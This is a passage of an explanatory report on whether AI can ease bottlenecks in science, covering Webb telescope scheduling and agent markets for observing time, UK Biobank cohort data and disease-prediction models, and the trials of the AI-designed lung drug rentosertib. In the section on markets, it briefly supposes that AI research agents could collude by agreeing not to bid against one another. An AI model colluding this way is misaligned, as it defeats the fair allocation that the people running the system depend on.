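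A neural network trained on familiar objects may remove a real but unusual signal, or create a false one that looks plausible. Astronomers can test for this by adding artificial objects to real images and checking what the software recovers. One Cycle 5 programme aims to make Webb's *high-contrast* images, which reveal faint objects beside bright stars, more sensitive by modelling the physics of the telescope and removing the starlight more accurately. It uses archived data, so it needs no new observing time.

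Archives are probably the easiest place for AI to help, because one team's use of stored data doesn't prevent another's. Teams usually have sole access to their Webb data for 12 months, but STScI will release the data from 2,275 of the Cycle 5 hours immediately. In 2021 a NASA-led team announced that ExoMiner, a neural network, had identified 301 candidates as genuine planets using archived data from the Kepler space telescope, which had stopped observing three years earlier. But Kepler had watched the same stars for years, so the result is a poor guide to how much Webb's archive will yield.

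Better scheduling would help less. A year has only 8,760 hours, 9% more than STScI awarded in Cycle 5, although shorter overheads would leave more of those hours for science. Astronomers already gain more than that without AI by using two instruments at once, so that while one studies the main target, another can record a neighbouring patch of sky. STScI approved 1,000 hours of such observations for one Cycle 5 survey, equal to an eighth of the main programme.

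The gains from choosing better targets have no such limit, at least while astronomers learn little from many observations. But choosing them requires a way to compare the value of different observations.

### Information per hour

One approach ranks observations by how much uncertainty they should remove for each hour of telescope time. If astronomers give a hypothesis a probability p of being true, their uncertainty in bits is

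H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An observation that is certain to settle the question removes H bits of uncertainty on average. H is highest at p = 0.5, where it is one bit, and falls to 0.29 bits at p = 0.95. A ten-hour observation that settles a question with even odds therefore yields 0.10 bits an hour. A two-hour check on something astronomers are already 95% sure of yields 0.14, so a ranking by bits per hour would put the routine check first.

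Bits measure uncertainty but not importance. DeBardeleben argues that urgency and consequences should count too, and that a rare, dangerous event may deserve attention even if the expected information gain is modest. Webb's Cycle 5 schedule, for example, sets aside 13.9 hours in case an asteroid threatens Earth.

The method also depends on the probabilities that people or AI systems supply. If everyone is 99% sure of an assumption, testing it is worth only 0.08 bits and will rank near the bottom, even if the assumption is wrong. DeBardeleben points out that every project in a programme can look sensible while all of them depend on the same mistaken assumption. Using several AI models may not reveal the mistake, because models that share training data can share errors. DeBardeleben therefore recommends that facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions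 behind the other projects.

Webb's reviewers sometimes choose such tests even when no time is formally reserved for them. In Cycle 5 they gave 139.5 hours to a programme on the *Hubble tension*, a disagreement between measurements of how fast the universe is expanding. One set of measurements relies on a chain of distances that starts with nearby stars. The programme is designed to avoid that chain, so it could help show whether an error in the chain causes the disagreement.

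### Markets for research agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose an *agentic economy* for science, in which human researchers and AI agents would negotiate and trade for scarce resources such as laboratory access. They argue that committees, reputation and informal contacts may be too slow for AI agents, which may need explicit prices, automatic contracts and verifiable records of past behaviour. Agents would also have to judge whether a hypothesis was worth the cost of testing.

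In a simple market for telescope time, every team might get 100 credits a year to bid for hours. Each bid would leave a team with fewer credits for its other ideas, which would restore some of the restraint that the effort of writing proposals provided before AI could write them. Unlike a cap on applications, the market would also let teams show how strongly they wanted each programme.

Fairness depends on how teams get their credits. If they buy them, rich institutions gain an advantage. If they earn them through past success, newcomers lose out. In Cycle 5, 46% of the scientists leading successful proposals had never led a Webb programme before. STScI hides proposers' identities so that reviewers concentrate on the science, but a market that relies on reputation would have to reveal them or verify their records anonymously. Giving every team equal credits might encourage large teams to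 split into small ones.

Prices would also fail to reflect much of the value of research. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that economic value cannot capture every outcome, and that markets for knowledge need careful design to avoid failure. A team will bid what a programme is worth to the team, but most of the benefit may go to other people once the data are public. Teams would therefore tend to bid too little for large open surveys and too much for observations that mainly help their own careers. Agents might also collude, for instance by agreeing not to bid against one another.

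For these reasons, a market looks better suited to routine measurements with many similar users than to a telescope like Webb. Observatories can also speed up their decisions without a market. The first call of ESO's fast-track channel closed in June 2026 and drew 244 proposals for 460 hours (ESO, 2026). Observations were due to start on 1 September, less than three months after the deadline, whereas astronomers who met Webb's original Cycle 5 deadline waited more than eight months.

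## UK Biobank: data that can be copied from people who cannot

Medical researchers can use old measurements to study new questions, as astronomers do with telescope archives. Many of those measurements come from a *cohort*, a group of study participants whom researchers follow over time. The charity UK Biobank runs one of the largest. It recruited about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, nearly all aged 40 to 69, and has followed their health since then through hospital, cancer and death records.

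Each volunteer spent two to three hours at one of 22 assessment centres, according to Polish Express' *Dane medyczne pół miliona Brytyjczyków wystawione na sprzedaż. Rząd potwierdza incydent*. Staff took physical measurements such as weight and blood pressure, collected blood and urine, and asked about diet, habits and past illnesses. The charity later added the complete DNA sequence of every participant and measurements of proteins in the blood. An imaging programme that began in 2014 covers 100,000 participants, and up to 60,000 are to have a second scan. Wikipedia's *UK Biobank* describes the DNA, protein and imaging collections as the largest in the world.

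### Records that thousands of teams can share

Any number of teams can analyse the records at once, and some 30,000 researchers have used them since 2012. The data have contributed to more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers, according to *Ofrecen en China por internet datos de salud de 500.000 miembros*, an Associated Press report published by América TeVé. Access is cheap compared with building a cohort. Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Data Access Quick Guide UK Biobank* (2020) listed fees totalling at most £2,250 before tax for a data-only project.

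AI can therefore do far more reasoning about the same records. *DoAtlas-2* (2026) describes an AI system that searches health data for causes of disease, using an average of about 780 million tokens (word fragments that a language model reads or writes) per research question. The system's main cohort, the Human Phenotype Project, had enrolled 27,916 people by December 2024, and fewer than half had completed their first detailed visit. The system's developers could double its token use in a day, but they could not double the number of visits that quickly.

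Heavy reuse of a dataset produces more false positives. If researchers test 10,000 false hypotheses on it at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will look true by chance. They can set a stricter threshold, but then they need more cases to detect a real effect. Repeating the analysis in another cohort is a better check, but someone has to recruit that cohort.

Copies are also hard to recall. Until late 2024, approved researchers could download the data to their own computers, and some later accidentally posted files on the code-sharing site GitHub. Arab48's *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026) reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 takedown notices in the second half of 2025. The files contained no names, but journalists found one volunteer's diagnoses using only a month and year of birth and details of an operation.

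In April 2026 sellers on the Chinese site Alibaba advertised data on all 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data, and UK Biobank cut off the three research institutions responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Biobank Data Leak*. UK Biobank also closed its research platform for a time, which stopped the work of uninvolved teams. Many researchers can use the same records, but UK Biobank can collect more only while volunteers trust it.

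### Blood that each test uses up

UK Biobank took about 50 ml of blood from each participant at the first visit. A later sample can't replace it, because blood from someone who now has dementia doesn't show what their blood contained in 2008, years before the diagnosis.

The charity therefore tries to turn each sample into data that everyone can use. Under UK Biobank's *Sample release policy and procedures*, a test should normally cover all 500,000 participants or a large random subset, use very little material and measure many substances at once. The charity is unlikely to approve a test that repeats one it has already done or is considering. Applicants must also show that they need a cohort that gave blood before falling ill, and convenience does not count as a reason. A request for blood from a few hundred stroke patients and a few hundred healthy participants will probably fail, because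 stroke is common and other studies have already covered it. The rules for DNA are more flexible, because laboratories can keep white blood cells growing indefinitely and extract more of the same DNA.

An access committee that meets every three months decides on these requests, according to Yale School of Public Health's *UK Biobank*. An AI system could draft an application in minutes and then wait nearly three months for an answer.

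At present, however, the speed of retrieval from the freezer seems to be a tighter limit than the supply of blood. According to UK Biobank's *biological samples* page, the robot in its freezer near Manchester can retrieve about 250,000 samples a year, so taking one tube for every participant would occupy it for two years. The charity planned to move the samples in 2026 to new freezers in Manchester, which should handle about a million a year and cut this to six months. More than 90% of the material remains unused after over a decade of research, and at the same average rate of use the rest would last more than a century.

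Demand for different types of sample varies widely around that average. No project has used the saliva that 120,000 participants gave, because it is sticky and hard to work with. Researchers ask most often for the *buffy coat*, a layer of white blood cells and platelets. The most useful tubes from particular participants could run out much sooner than the collection as a whole, especially if AI makes it easier to think of reasons to test them.

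A project announced in October 2026 is an example of the policy. EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026) reports that a UK-backed programme is paying IMU Biosciences to collect immune data from 80,000 blood samples, and that the company plans to return the results for other approved researchers to use. The award is about £20 a sample, though it may not cover the full cost.

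Some questions, such as those that require a brain scan, can't be answered from frozen samples and need the volunteers themselves. UK Biobank applies strict criteria to requests to contact participants again. The surviving participants are now roughly 56 to 89 years old, so researchers have limited time to measure some of them again. Starting a new cohort is slow. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and can take longer if they must have an unusual characteristic.

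### The arithmetic of waiting

A cohort study also has to wait for people to fall ill. If N people each have a chance r of developing a disease in a given year, the expected number of cases after t years is about N × r × t, as long as the disease is rare. The table assumes that 1 in 1,000 people develop the disease each year.

| People followed | New cases a year | Years to reach 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
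| 5,000 | 5 | 200 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 |

The first row could represent UK Biobank participants with a rare genetic variant. With five cases in a year, chance dominates, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying yearly average is 1.6 to 11.7. With 500 cases, the interval is 457 to 546, so researchers can detect much smaller differences in risk.

Cancer as a whole is more common than the disease in the table. UA.News' *500 models predict risks of 20 cancer types* describes a study of 463,620 UK Biobank participants, of whom 57,055 were diagnosed with cancer over about 18 years. That is roughly 3,200 a year, but the number of cases in each group falls quickly once researchers divide them by cancer type, age and genetic background.

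The shortage of cases is a capacity limit that a larger cohort eases. Our Future Health, a newer British cohort, had 1.9 million participants in *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants* (Straub, 2026). At 1 case per 1,000 people a year, it would produce 1,900 cases a year.

A larger cohort does little to shorten the wait for slow effects to appear. Suppose a new chemical causes a cancer that typically appears 20 years after exposure. If people first encounter the chemical in 2026, most cases will appear around 2046, whether researchers follow 500,000 people or 50 million. The larger cohort might reveal the danger somewhat sooner through a few unusually early cases, but it could not show the full 20-year risk before 2046. UK Biobank's earliest recruits reach 20 years of follow-up in 2026 and its last in 2030. Participants in Our Future Health will not reach 20 years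 until the 2040s.

Researchers can avoid the wait if the exposure happened long ago and left a trace. If they run a test invented in 2026 on blood drawn in 2008, they already have 18 years of follow-up. This is how scientists found proteins in UK Biobank's stored blood that help detect dementia 15 years before diagnosis. AI could make such tests more informative, but only for people whose blood was frozen at the time.

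### Delphi-2M and its successors

Delphi-2M is the best-known AI model built on these records. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict a person's next diagnosis instead of the next word. They trained the model on the histories of 402,799 UK Biobank participants, along with their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. They gave it only about 2.2 million parameters because their tests showed that a larger model would not do better without more data.

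The model assigns a daily rate λᵢ to each of 1,256 diseases and to death. If the rates add up to Λ, the average wait for the next event is 1/Λ days, and the chance that this event will be disease i is λᵢ/Λ. With a total of 0.002 a day, for example, the average wait is 500 days, and a disease with a rate of 0.0001 has a 5% chance of coming next. The model can draw an event at random from these probabilities, add it to the person's history and repeat to simulate decades of health.

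Shmatko and colleagues measured accuracy with the *AUC*, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a person who develops the disease than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Among participants left out of the training data, Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors already use. It predicted diabetes less accurately than HbA1c, a single blood test that reflects average blood sugar.

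Delphi-2M's simulations are more accurate for groups than for individuals. Starting from each person's history up to age 60, the model correctly predicted about 17% of diagnoses in the first year and under 14% after 20 years, compared with 12 to 13% using age and sex alone. Across the whole group, the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones, which could help health services plan ahead. Shmatko and colleagues also trained a second model entirely on simulated patients, and it reached an AUC of 0.74. Simulated records could therefore let more teams build such models without access to real patient histories.

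Delphi-2M also learned the biases and gaps in UK Biobank's data. The volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, and the records contain no deaths before recruitment because participants had to be alive to enrol. Some participants lack hospital or family-doctor records. The model predicted a rate of septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, about eight times higher for people with any other hospital record than for people without one. Real illness accounts for part of that difference, but missing records probably contribute too.

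When Shmatko and colleagues ran Delphi-2M unchanged on 1.93 million people in Danish registers, its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. The drop is small, especially as the Danish data lacked information on weight, smoking and drinking. Sina's *Fabian Theis 团队新作* (2026) reports a much worse result on All of Us, a large American cohort, where Delphi-2M scored 0.535 for the year ahead, barely better than guessing.

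The developers of a rival model, RisQ, at the Technical University of Munich and Helmholtz Munich ran the American test. They trained RisQ on about 488,000 UK Biobank participants, using genetic data, blood tests and medicines as well as diagnoses. Without retraining, it scored 0.703 on 257,000 Americans, down from 0.791 in the British cohort. The two American scores suggest that a better model can reduce the problem of unrepresentative volunteers, though it would be useful for a team with no model in the comparison to run it.

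RisQ also offers some evidence that AI can make better use of a limited number of cases. Its developers compared a single model trained on many diseases with separate models for each disease, using the C-index, which is related to the AUC but also accounts for when people fall ill. For the rarest fifth of diseases, the joint model scored 0.753 and the separate models 0.518. A joint model can apply what it learns from diseases with many cases to related diseases with few.

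A version of RisQ trained on only five years of outcomes scored 0.730 when predicting over ten years, close to the 0.742 of a version trained on ten years of outcomes. This probably works because the cohort includes older people, whose outcomes show what tends to happen to younger ones. It would not work for the new chemical, because no older group has been exposed to it for 20 years.

### Predicting an illness and changing its course

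A model can predict a disease well without showing how to prevent it. Suppose half of a population has a 10% risk of a heart attack and the other half has a 2% risk. Doctors prescribe a drug that does nothing to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Among the people who take it, 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4% have heart attacks, compared with 3.6% of those who don't, so the drug appears to more than double the risk.

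Statisticians call this *confounding*, which occurs when something that influences who gets the treatment also influences the outcome. If the records show which group each patient belonged to, researchers can compare like with like and the false effect disappears. AI can help by adjusting for hundreds of measured differences at once, but it can't reliably adjust for something nobody recorded, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looked frail. A larger cohort makes the estimate more precise but leaves this bias in place. A trial that assigns the treatment at random removes the problem because the doctor no longer decides who receives it.

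Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating Delphi-2M's patterns as causes that doctors could act on. For example, deleting a patient's hospital record would lower the model's predicted risk of septicaemia but not the patient's actual risk.

*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) tests a more ambitious use of cohort data. The researchers trained a model, HealthFormer, on 667 kinds of measurement from more than 15,000 people in the Human Phenotype Project. They then used it to predict how individuals would respond in a nutrition trial that was not in its training data. For diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two usual readings), the correlation between predicted and actual six-month changes was 0.78.

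That is a strong result, but part of it may come from regression to the mean. People with an unusually high first reading tend to have a lower one next time even if nothing is done, so a model can predict individual changes without knowing what the diet does. The trial also lasted six months and measured blood markers, so it does not show whether the model can predict a treatment's effect on heart attacks ten years later.

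### Genetic variants as natural experiments

Researchers can sometimes find something close to random assignment inside a cohort. For most genes, a child inherits one of each parent's two copies at random. *Mendelian randomization* uses this randomness to estimate the effect of a trait, such as cholesterol, on a disease. If people with a variant that raises cholesterol also have more heart disease, cholesterol probably contributes to the disease, because habits and medical treatment don't affect which variant a person inherits.

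The simplest estimate divides the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the trait:

effect of trait on disease = β(disease) / β(trait).

Suppose a variant raises LDL cholesterol by 0.1 mmol per litre and multiplies the odds of heart disease by 1.05. The β for the disease is the logarithm of that multiplier. An increase of 1 mmol per litre, ten times as large, should then multiply the odds by 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6. These numbers are invented, but real effects are often this small, which is why the method needs very large cohorts.

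The estimate depends on three assumptions:

1. The variant really affects the trait. Researchers can check this directly.
2. Nothing else links the variant to the disease. Ancestry can break this assumption if a variant is more common in a group that also has a different diet or poorer health care.
3. The variant affects the disease only through the trait. Many genes do several things, so this is often the hardest assumption to defend.

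Researchers can look for signs that the second and third assumptions fail, for instance by checking whether many variants give the same result, but they can't prove that the assumptions hold.

The method also partly avoids the duration limit. Carriers have lived with the effect of a variant since before birth, so a cohort of 60-year-olds already contains 60 years of exposure. But the method may overstate a drug's benefit, because a lifetime of slightly lower cholesterol may do more good than a few years on a drug started at 60.

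Drug researchers use genetic variants near the gene for a drug's target as a stand-in for the drug. *Validation of L-type calcium channel blocker amlodipine as a novel ADHD treatment* combines this approach with comparisons across species and evidence from medical records to study a common blood-pressure medicine. Agreement between such different kinds of evidence makes a drug a better candidate for a trial, but it doesn't establish the right dose, the side effects in people with the condition or how much patients would benefit.

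Differences between people who volunteer and people who don't can also distort genetic evidence, a problem that *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) addresses. Suppose a genetic variant makes people more willing to join a study, while a disease makes them less willing. Sick people who join will then tend to carry the variant more often than sick people who don't, and the variant and the disease can appear related among volunteers even if they are unrelated in the population.

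UK Biobank's size also helps people less when few of its participants share their ancestry. *Mendelian randomization in a multi-ancestry world* (2025) notes that the Ugandan Genome Resource has about 6,500 participants and the Mexican Biobank about 6,000, and that genetic tools designed for Europeans can work less well in other populations. Uganda and Mexico could recruit far more people with enough money and time. Iceland could not match UK Biobank's size even by enrolling everyone, because its population is smaller than the number of UK Biobank participants.

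## Rentosertib: an AI-designed drug in human trials

Cohort studies can suggest that a drug should work, but regulators normally approve a new drug only after trials in people. These trials have three phases: phase 1 mainly checks the drug's safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that it helps patients, and phase 3 looks for proof of benefit in a larger group. Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is among the first AI-designed drugs to reach phase 3.

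Insilico designed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease of unknown cause that gradually scars the lungs. About 5 million people have IPF, and median survival is three to four years. Two older drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the scarring but do not stop it.

### Two and a half years to the first human dose

According to Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*, the project began in 2019. One AI system searched data on the disease and picked out TNIK, a protein not previously linked to fibrosis. A second system proposed small molecules to attach to and block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones. Insilico says it had a candidate within 18 months, compared with the usual four and a half years. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports 30 months from the start of the project to the first test in people.

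| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Project begins |
| Mid-2020 to mid-2021 | Insilico chooses its candidate |
| Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | First human dose |
| February 2023 | US regulator grants orphan status, which offers incentives for rare-disease drugs |
| 2024 | Insilico publishes phase 1 results |
| 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes phase 2a results |
| September 2026 | First patient takes the drug in phase 3 |
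| 2029 or 2030 | Earliest likely approval |

The second and third dates were calculated from the reported intervals. The last is based on an estimate by Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, who leads the phase 3 trial. Xu said in the announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years from the start of phase 3 under favourable conditions.

By December 2026, rentosertib had spent two and a half years in development before its first human dose and about five years after it. If it is approved in 2029 or 2030, human testing and review will have taken seven to nine years out of a total of ten to twelve. If the design stage would normally have taken four and a half years, AI saved about three of them, making the whole programme about a fifth shorter. Designing the drug instantly would have saved only another 18 months.

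Much of the time in human testing is spent on work other than treatment. Each phase 2a patient took the drug for only 12 weeks, but preparing the trials, finding patients and analysing results took years. AI is already helping with some of this work. In Waight (2026), *Cash in as drug companies get an AI boost*, Mene Pangalos, a former research head at AstraZeneca, says AI is taking a year or two off research or development but "not taking a seven-year process down to one".

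### Seventy-one patients

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, an early and fairly small phase 2 trial. The trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China and randomly assigned them to four groups of 17 or 18. Three groups took rentosertib for 12 weeks, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Patients could continue their usual IPF medicines.

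The trial's main purpose was to test safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that patients tolerated the drug, with rare side effects that included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

The trial attracted attention for a change in *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which usually falls as IPF progresses. According to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*, forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6 ml). Coughing improved in the 60 mg group, but the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

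The difference between the two groups is 119 ml. Combining their intervals gives a rough 95% interval of −10 to 250 ml for this difference, which narrowly includes the possibility that the drug has no effect. The 60 mg group also did best of the three treated groups, and the best result among several small groups is usually partly due to luck. But the benefit tended to grow with the dose, as expected if the drug works. The result was a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that rentosertib helps patients.

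### Why half the effect needs four times the patients

Lung capacity varies a lot between patients and between visits, so a trial needs enough people for this variation to average out. If σ is the standard deviation of patients' changes in lung capacity and each group has n patients, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' average changes is σ√(2/n). Halving this error therefore takes four times as many patients.

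Suppose researchers want a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, and accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when none exists. Each group then needs

n = 2(1.96 + 1.28)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 21 σ²/Δ².

Because Δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of patients needed. The phase 2a intervals imply a σ of about 190 ml over 12 weeks. The table uses 300 ml because patients have more time to diverge over a year.

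| Difference to detect | Patients per group | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|
| 120 ml | 131 | 262 |
| 60 ml | 525 | 1,050 |
| 30 ml | 2,100 | 4,200 |

The same reasoning explains why phase 2a was inconclusive. With 18 patients in a group and a standard deviation of 190 ml, a trial has only about an even chance of detecting a real difference of 120 ml.

### What phase 3 has to show

Insilico's phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. Each patient will take part for 52 weeks, and the main measure is how fast forced vital capacity declines.

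If the trial has two equal groups and σ is 300 ml, it has about a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 120 ml, roughly the one seen in phase 2a. If the true difference is 60 ml, the chance falls to 43%, so a useful drug would probably fail the test. The chances may be higher than this, because the trial's measure uses data from the whole year, and the difference from placebo should grow over time if the drug keeps slowing the scarring. Patients dropping out would lower them.

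Other companies have run larger trials. *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis* lists two completed 52-week trials of inhaled treprostinil in IPF, with 598 and 597 patients, and a trial of another drug, admilparant, that plans to enrol 1,255. A convincing trial of rentosertib therefore probably needs around 300 patients if the early result holds up and around 1,000 if the real effect is half as large. Either trial would take three to four years to lead to approval. Using more hospitals could speed up recruitment, but it would not shorten the 52 weeks of treatment.

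Even a clear result would leave some questions open. *Efficacy and Safety of Inhaled Treprostinil in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* pools the two treprostinil trials, with nearly 1,200 patients, and finds that the drug preserved lung capacity, but there were too few patients to establish that it saves lives. Lung capacity is partly a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that stands in for what patients care about most. The phase 2a investigators also called for trials in more varied patients from around the world, but the phase 3 trial will recruit only in China.

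### The record of AI-derived drugs

A 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group covered about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials. According to ProMarket, their success rate in phase 1 was 80 to 90%, compared with about 50% historically. In phase 2, it was about 40%, which is typical for the industry.

These samples are very small. If 21 of 24 molecules pass phase 1, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from 68% to 97%, so an improvement over a 50% success rate is fairly convincing. If 4 of 10 pass phase 2, the interval runs from 12% to 74%. A sample of that size would not show whether AI was making drugs much more likely to work or much less likely.

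Whether a trial success rate is an improvement also depends on the baseline. People in the industry often say that about 10% of drugs entering phase 1 win approval. A&O Shearman's *AI In Life Sciences* (2026) quotes a lower figure of 6.7% from the data company Citeline, which reports that 47% of programmes complete phase 1, 28% complete phase 2 and 55% complete phase 3. A 40% success rate in phase 2 would be a real improvement on Citeline's 28%.

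Trial results for AI-developed drugs are arriving slowly. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and only eight phase 2. Faster, Please's *Must AI cure cancer?* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate, based on roughly 100 AI-developed candidates, of an overall success rate of about 10%, compared with 6% historically. Because so few AI-developed drugs have completed phase 2, this estimate must rest largely on early results.

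In *Drug CEOs Balk at AI Hype on New Drugs*, Johnson reports that drug company executives said in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet approved any AI-designed drug. But the FDA does not record whether AI helped discover a drug, so any claim about a first approval depends on which drugs one counts as AI-designed. Claims about phase 3 firsts depend on this too. Rentosertib has no phase 3 result yet, and some people also count zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that reached phase 3 earlier, as AI-derived.

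Running many experiments has not guaranteed success in patients. Recursion has a huge robotic cell laboratory but had shelved three of its drugs by September 2025, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals says his company hired about 50 AI firms to mine data on 10,000 compounds and got no successful drugs.

### Eroom's law and misleading mice

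Drug research was becoming less productive long before AI companies joined it. In 2012, the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues named the trend *Eroom's law*, which is Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) spelled backwards. According to Asimov Press' *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug has doubled roughly every nine years since the 1950s, an increase of about 8% a year. The number of drugs approved per billion dollars fell almost 80-fold between 1950 and 2010.

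This happened while chemists were getting much faster at making and testing molecules. Scannell argues that much of the explanation lies in *disease models*, the stand-ins for patients used before human trials, such as a dish of cells or a mouse with artificially scarred lungs. The *predictive validity* of a model is how well its results match what happens in patients. If validity is poor, companies pick drugs that help mice and then discover in expensive trials that the drugs do not help people. Scannell also argues that the problem gets worse because good models lead to good drugs, and researchers then move on to the remaining diseases, for which the models are poor.

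Making a test more predictive can improve the choice of drug more than testing many more candidates. Suppose a company ranks candidates with a mouse test and takes the top one into human trials. If results in mice have a correlation of 0.4 with benefit in patients and both follow bell curves, the top-ranked of 100 candidates will on average benefit patients 1.0 standard deviation more than a typical candidate. Testing 10,000 candidates raises this only to 1.5, while testing 100 with a correlation of 0.8 raises it to 2.0.

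In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) argues from the trial record that AI's clear improvements so far are mostly in the number and chemical quality of drug candidates. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the body tolerates and processes a drug, which depends on good chemistry. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target helps the patient, and a better molecule won't help if the idea about the disease is wrong. Pearlman doubts that AI will soon fix this, because it works best between known data points and scientists have measured very little of human biology.

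AI also predicted rentosertib's target, so the phase 3 trial will test the choice of target as well as the molecule. Before the human trials, the drug reduced scarring in several kinds of mice and rats. These animals may not closely match patients, because researchers induce their fibrosis, whereas IPF develops over years in older people. One drug's success or failure will provide little evidence about AI's predictions in general.

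### Competition for trial patients

If AI produces many more drug candidates without making them more likely to work, the candidates will compete for the same patients. The venture capitalist Bruce Booth made this argument in an October 2026 essay about "drug abundance" on the LifeSciVC blog, which Pearlman summarises. Booth is generally optimistic about AI in biology, but he expects the industry's productivity problems to get worse for three to five years before they improve.

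Booth argues that AI models work best on targets and types of molecule that are familiar from their training data, so small companies that can now design drugs cheaply tend to aim at the same proteins. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and more than 30 against each of at least 30 targets. These programmes need the same safety laboratories, manufacturing specialists and trial patients, and many will produce drugs no better than existing ones. If only ten of the 100 programmes on one target reached phase 3 with 600 patients each, they would need 6,000 patients.

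Booth compares this with a 2001 report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey, which predicted that the sequencing of the human genome would give companies too many poorly understood targets and raise their failure rates. Booth expects AI to crowd companies onto familiar targets instead. This wastes investors' money but is less wasteful for patients, and Booth accepts that patients may benefit if the best of many similar drugs wins.

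More drug candidates do not automatically lead to more approved drugs. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drugs in development has doubled while US approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. Formation Bio's business is making drug development more efficient, so it has an interest in stressing this bottleneck.

Patients for IPF trials are scarce even though the disease affects about 5 million people, because a trial can recruit only those who live near a participating hospital, meet its medical criteria and agree to take part. The rentosertib trial needs an average of only seven patients per centre, but a competing trial at the same hospital would recruit from the same group of patients.

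A successful treatment also makes later trials harder. Once it becomes standard, researchers generally have to test the next drug alongside it or against it, and the additional benefit they are looking for is often smaller. If that benefit is half as large, they need four times as many patients. Rentosertib will also have to compete on price. *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, in Drug Discovery News, notes that nintedanib and pirfenidone are about to become cheaper as their patents expire.

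### How much better candidates could save

Optimists reply that AI can relieve the shortage of patients by sending fewer bad drugs into trials. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a biotechnology investor accepts that the rising cost of clinical development is the main cause of Eroom's law but still expects AI to produce more and better medicines. Mint's *AI is transforming the pharma industry for the better* cites a model in which the early-stage gains alone raise the overall success rate from 5–10% to 9–18%.

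How much this helps depends on which phase's success rate improves. The next table shows the average number of trials for each drug that passes phase 3, based on Citeline's rates and assuming one trial per drug in each phase.

| Success rates | Phase 1 trials | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeline's figures | 13.8 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Phase 1 rises from 47% to 85% | 7.6 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
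| Phase 2 doubles from 28% to 56% | 6.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

In the model that Mint cites, better results in phase 1 nearly double the overall success rate. But they reduce only the number of phase 1 trials needed for each success, and those trials are usually the smallest. If phase 2 patients are in short supply, better phase 1 results add no new medicines. Doubling the phase 2 success rate reduces the number of trials needed in both of the first two phases. If the three phases need 50, 200 and 1,200 people per drug, the total for each success falls from about 4,200 people to about 3,200. Most of those 3,200 are in phase 3, and each drug that works still needs its own phase 3 trial.

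Drugs with larger effects could reduce the need for trial patients far more. If a drug improved lung capacity by 240 ml relative to placebo instead of 120 ml, a trial would need only about 66 patients instead of 262, by the formula above. If AI finds such drugs, it would reduce the size of trials as well as the number of failures, which is probably the best reason to think the shortage of patients will ease.

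Trials can also improve later candidates. *Clinic-in-the-Loop* argues that a well-measured failure can reveal what to change in a drug. Its example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. The treatment has cured some patients who had only months to live, and the essay says many successful therapies emerged after earlier versions failed in informative ways. More trials would give AI models more of the human data that Pearlman says they lack, although each round of learning would take as long as a trial.

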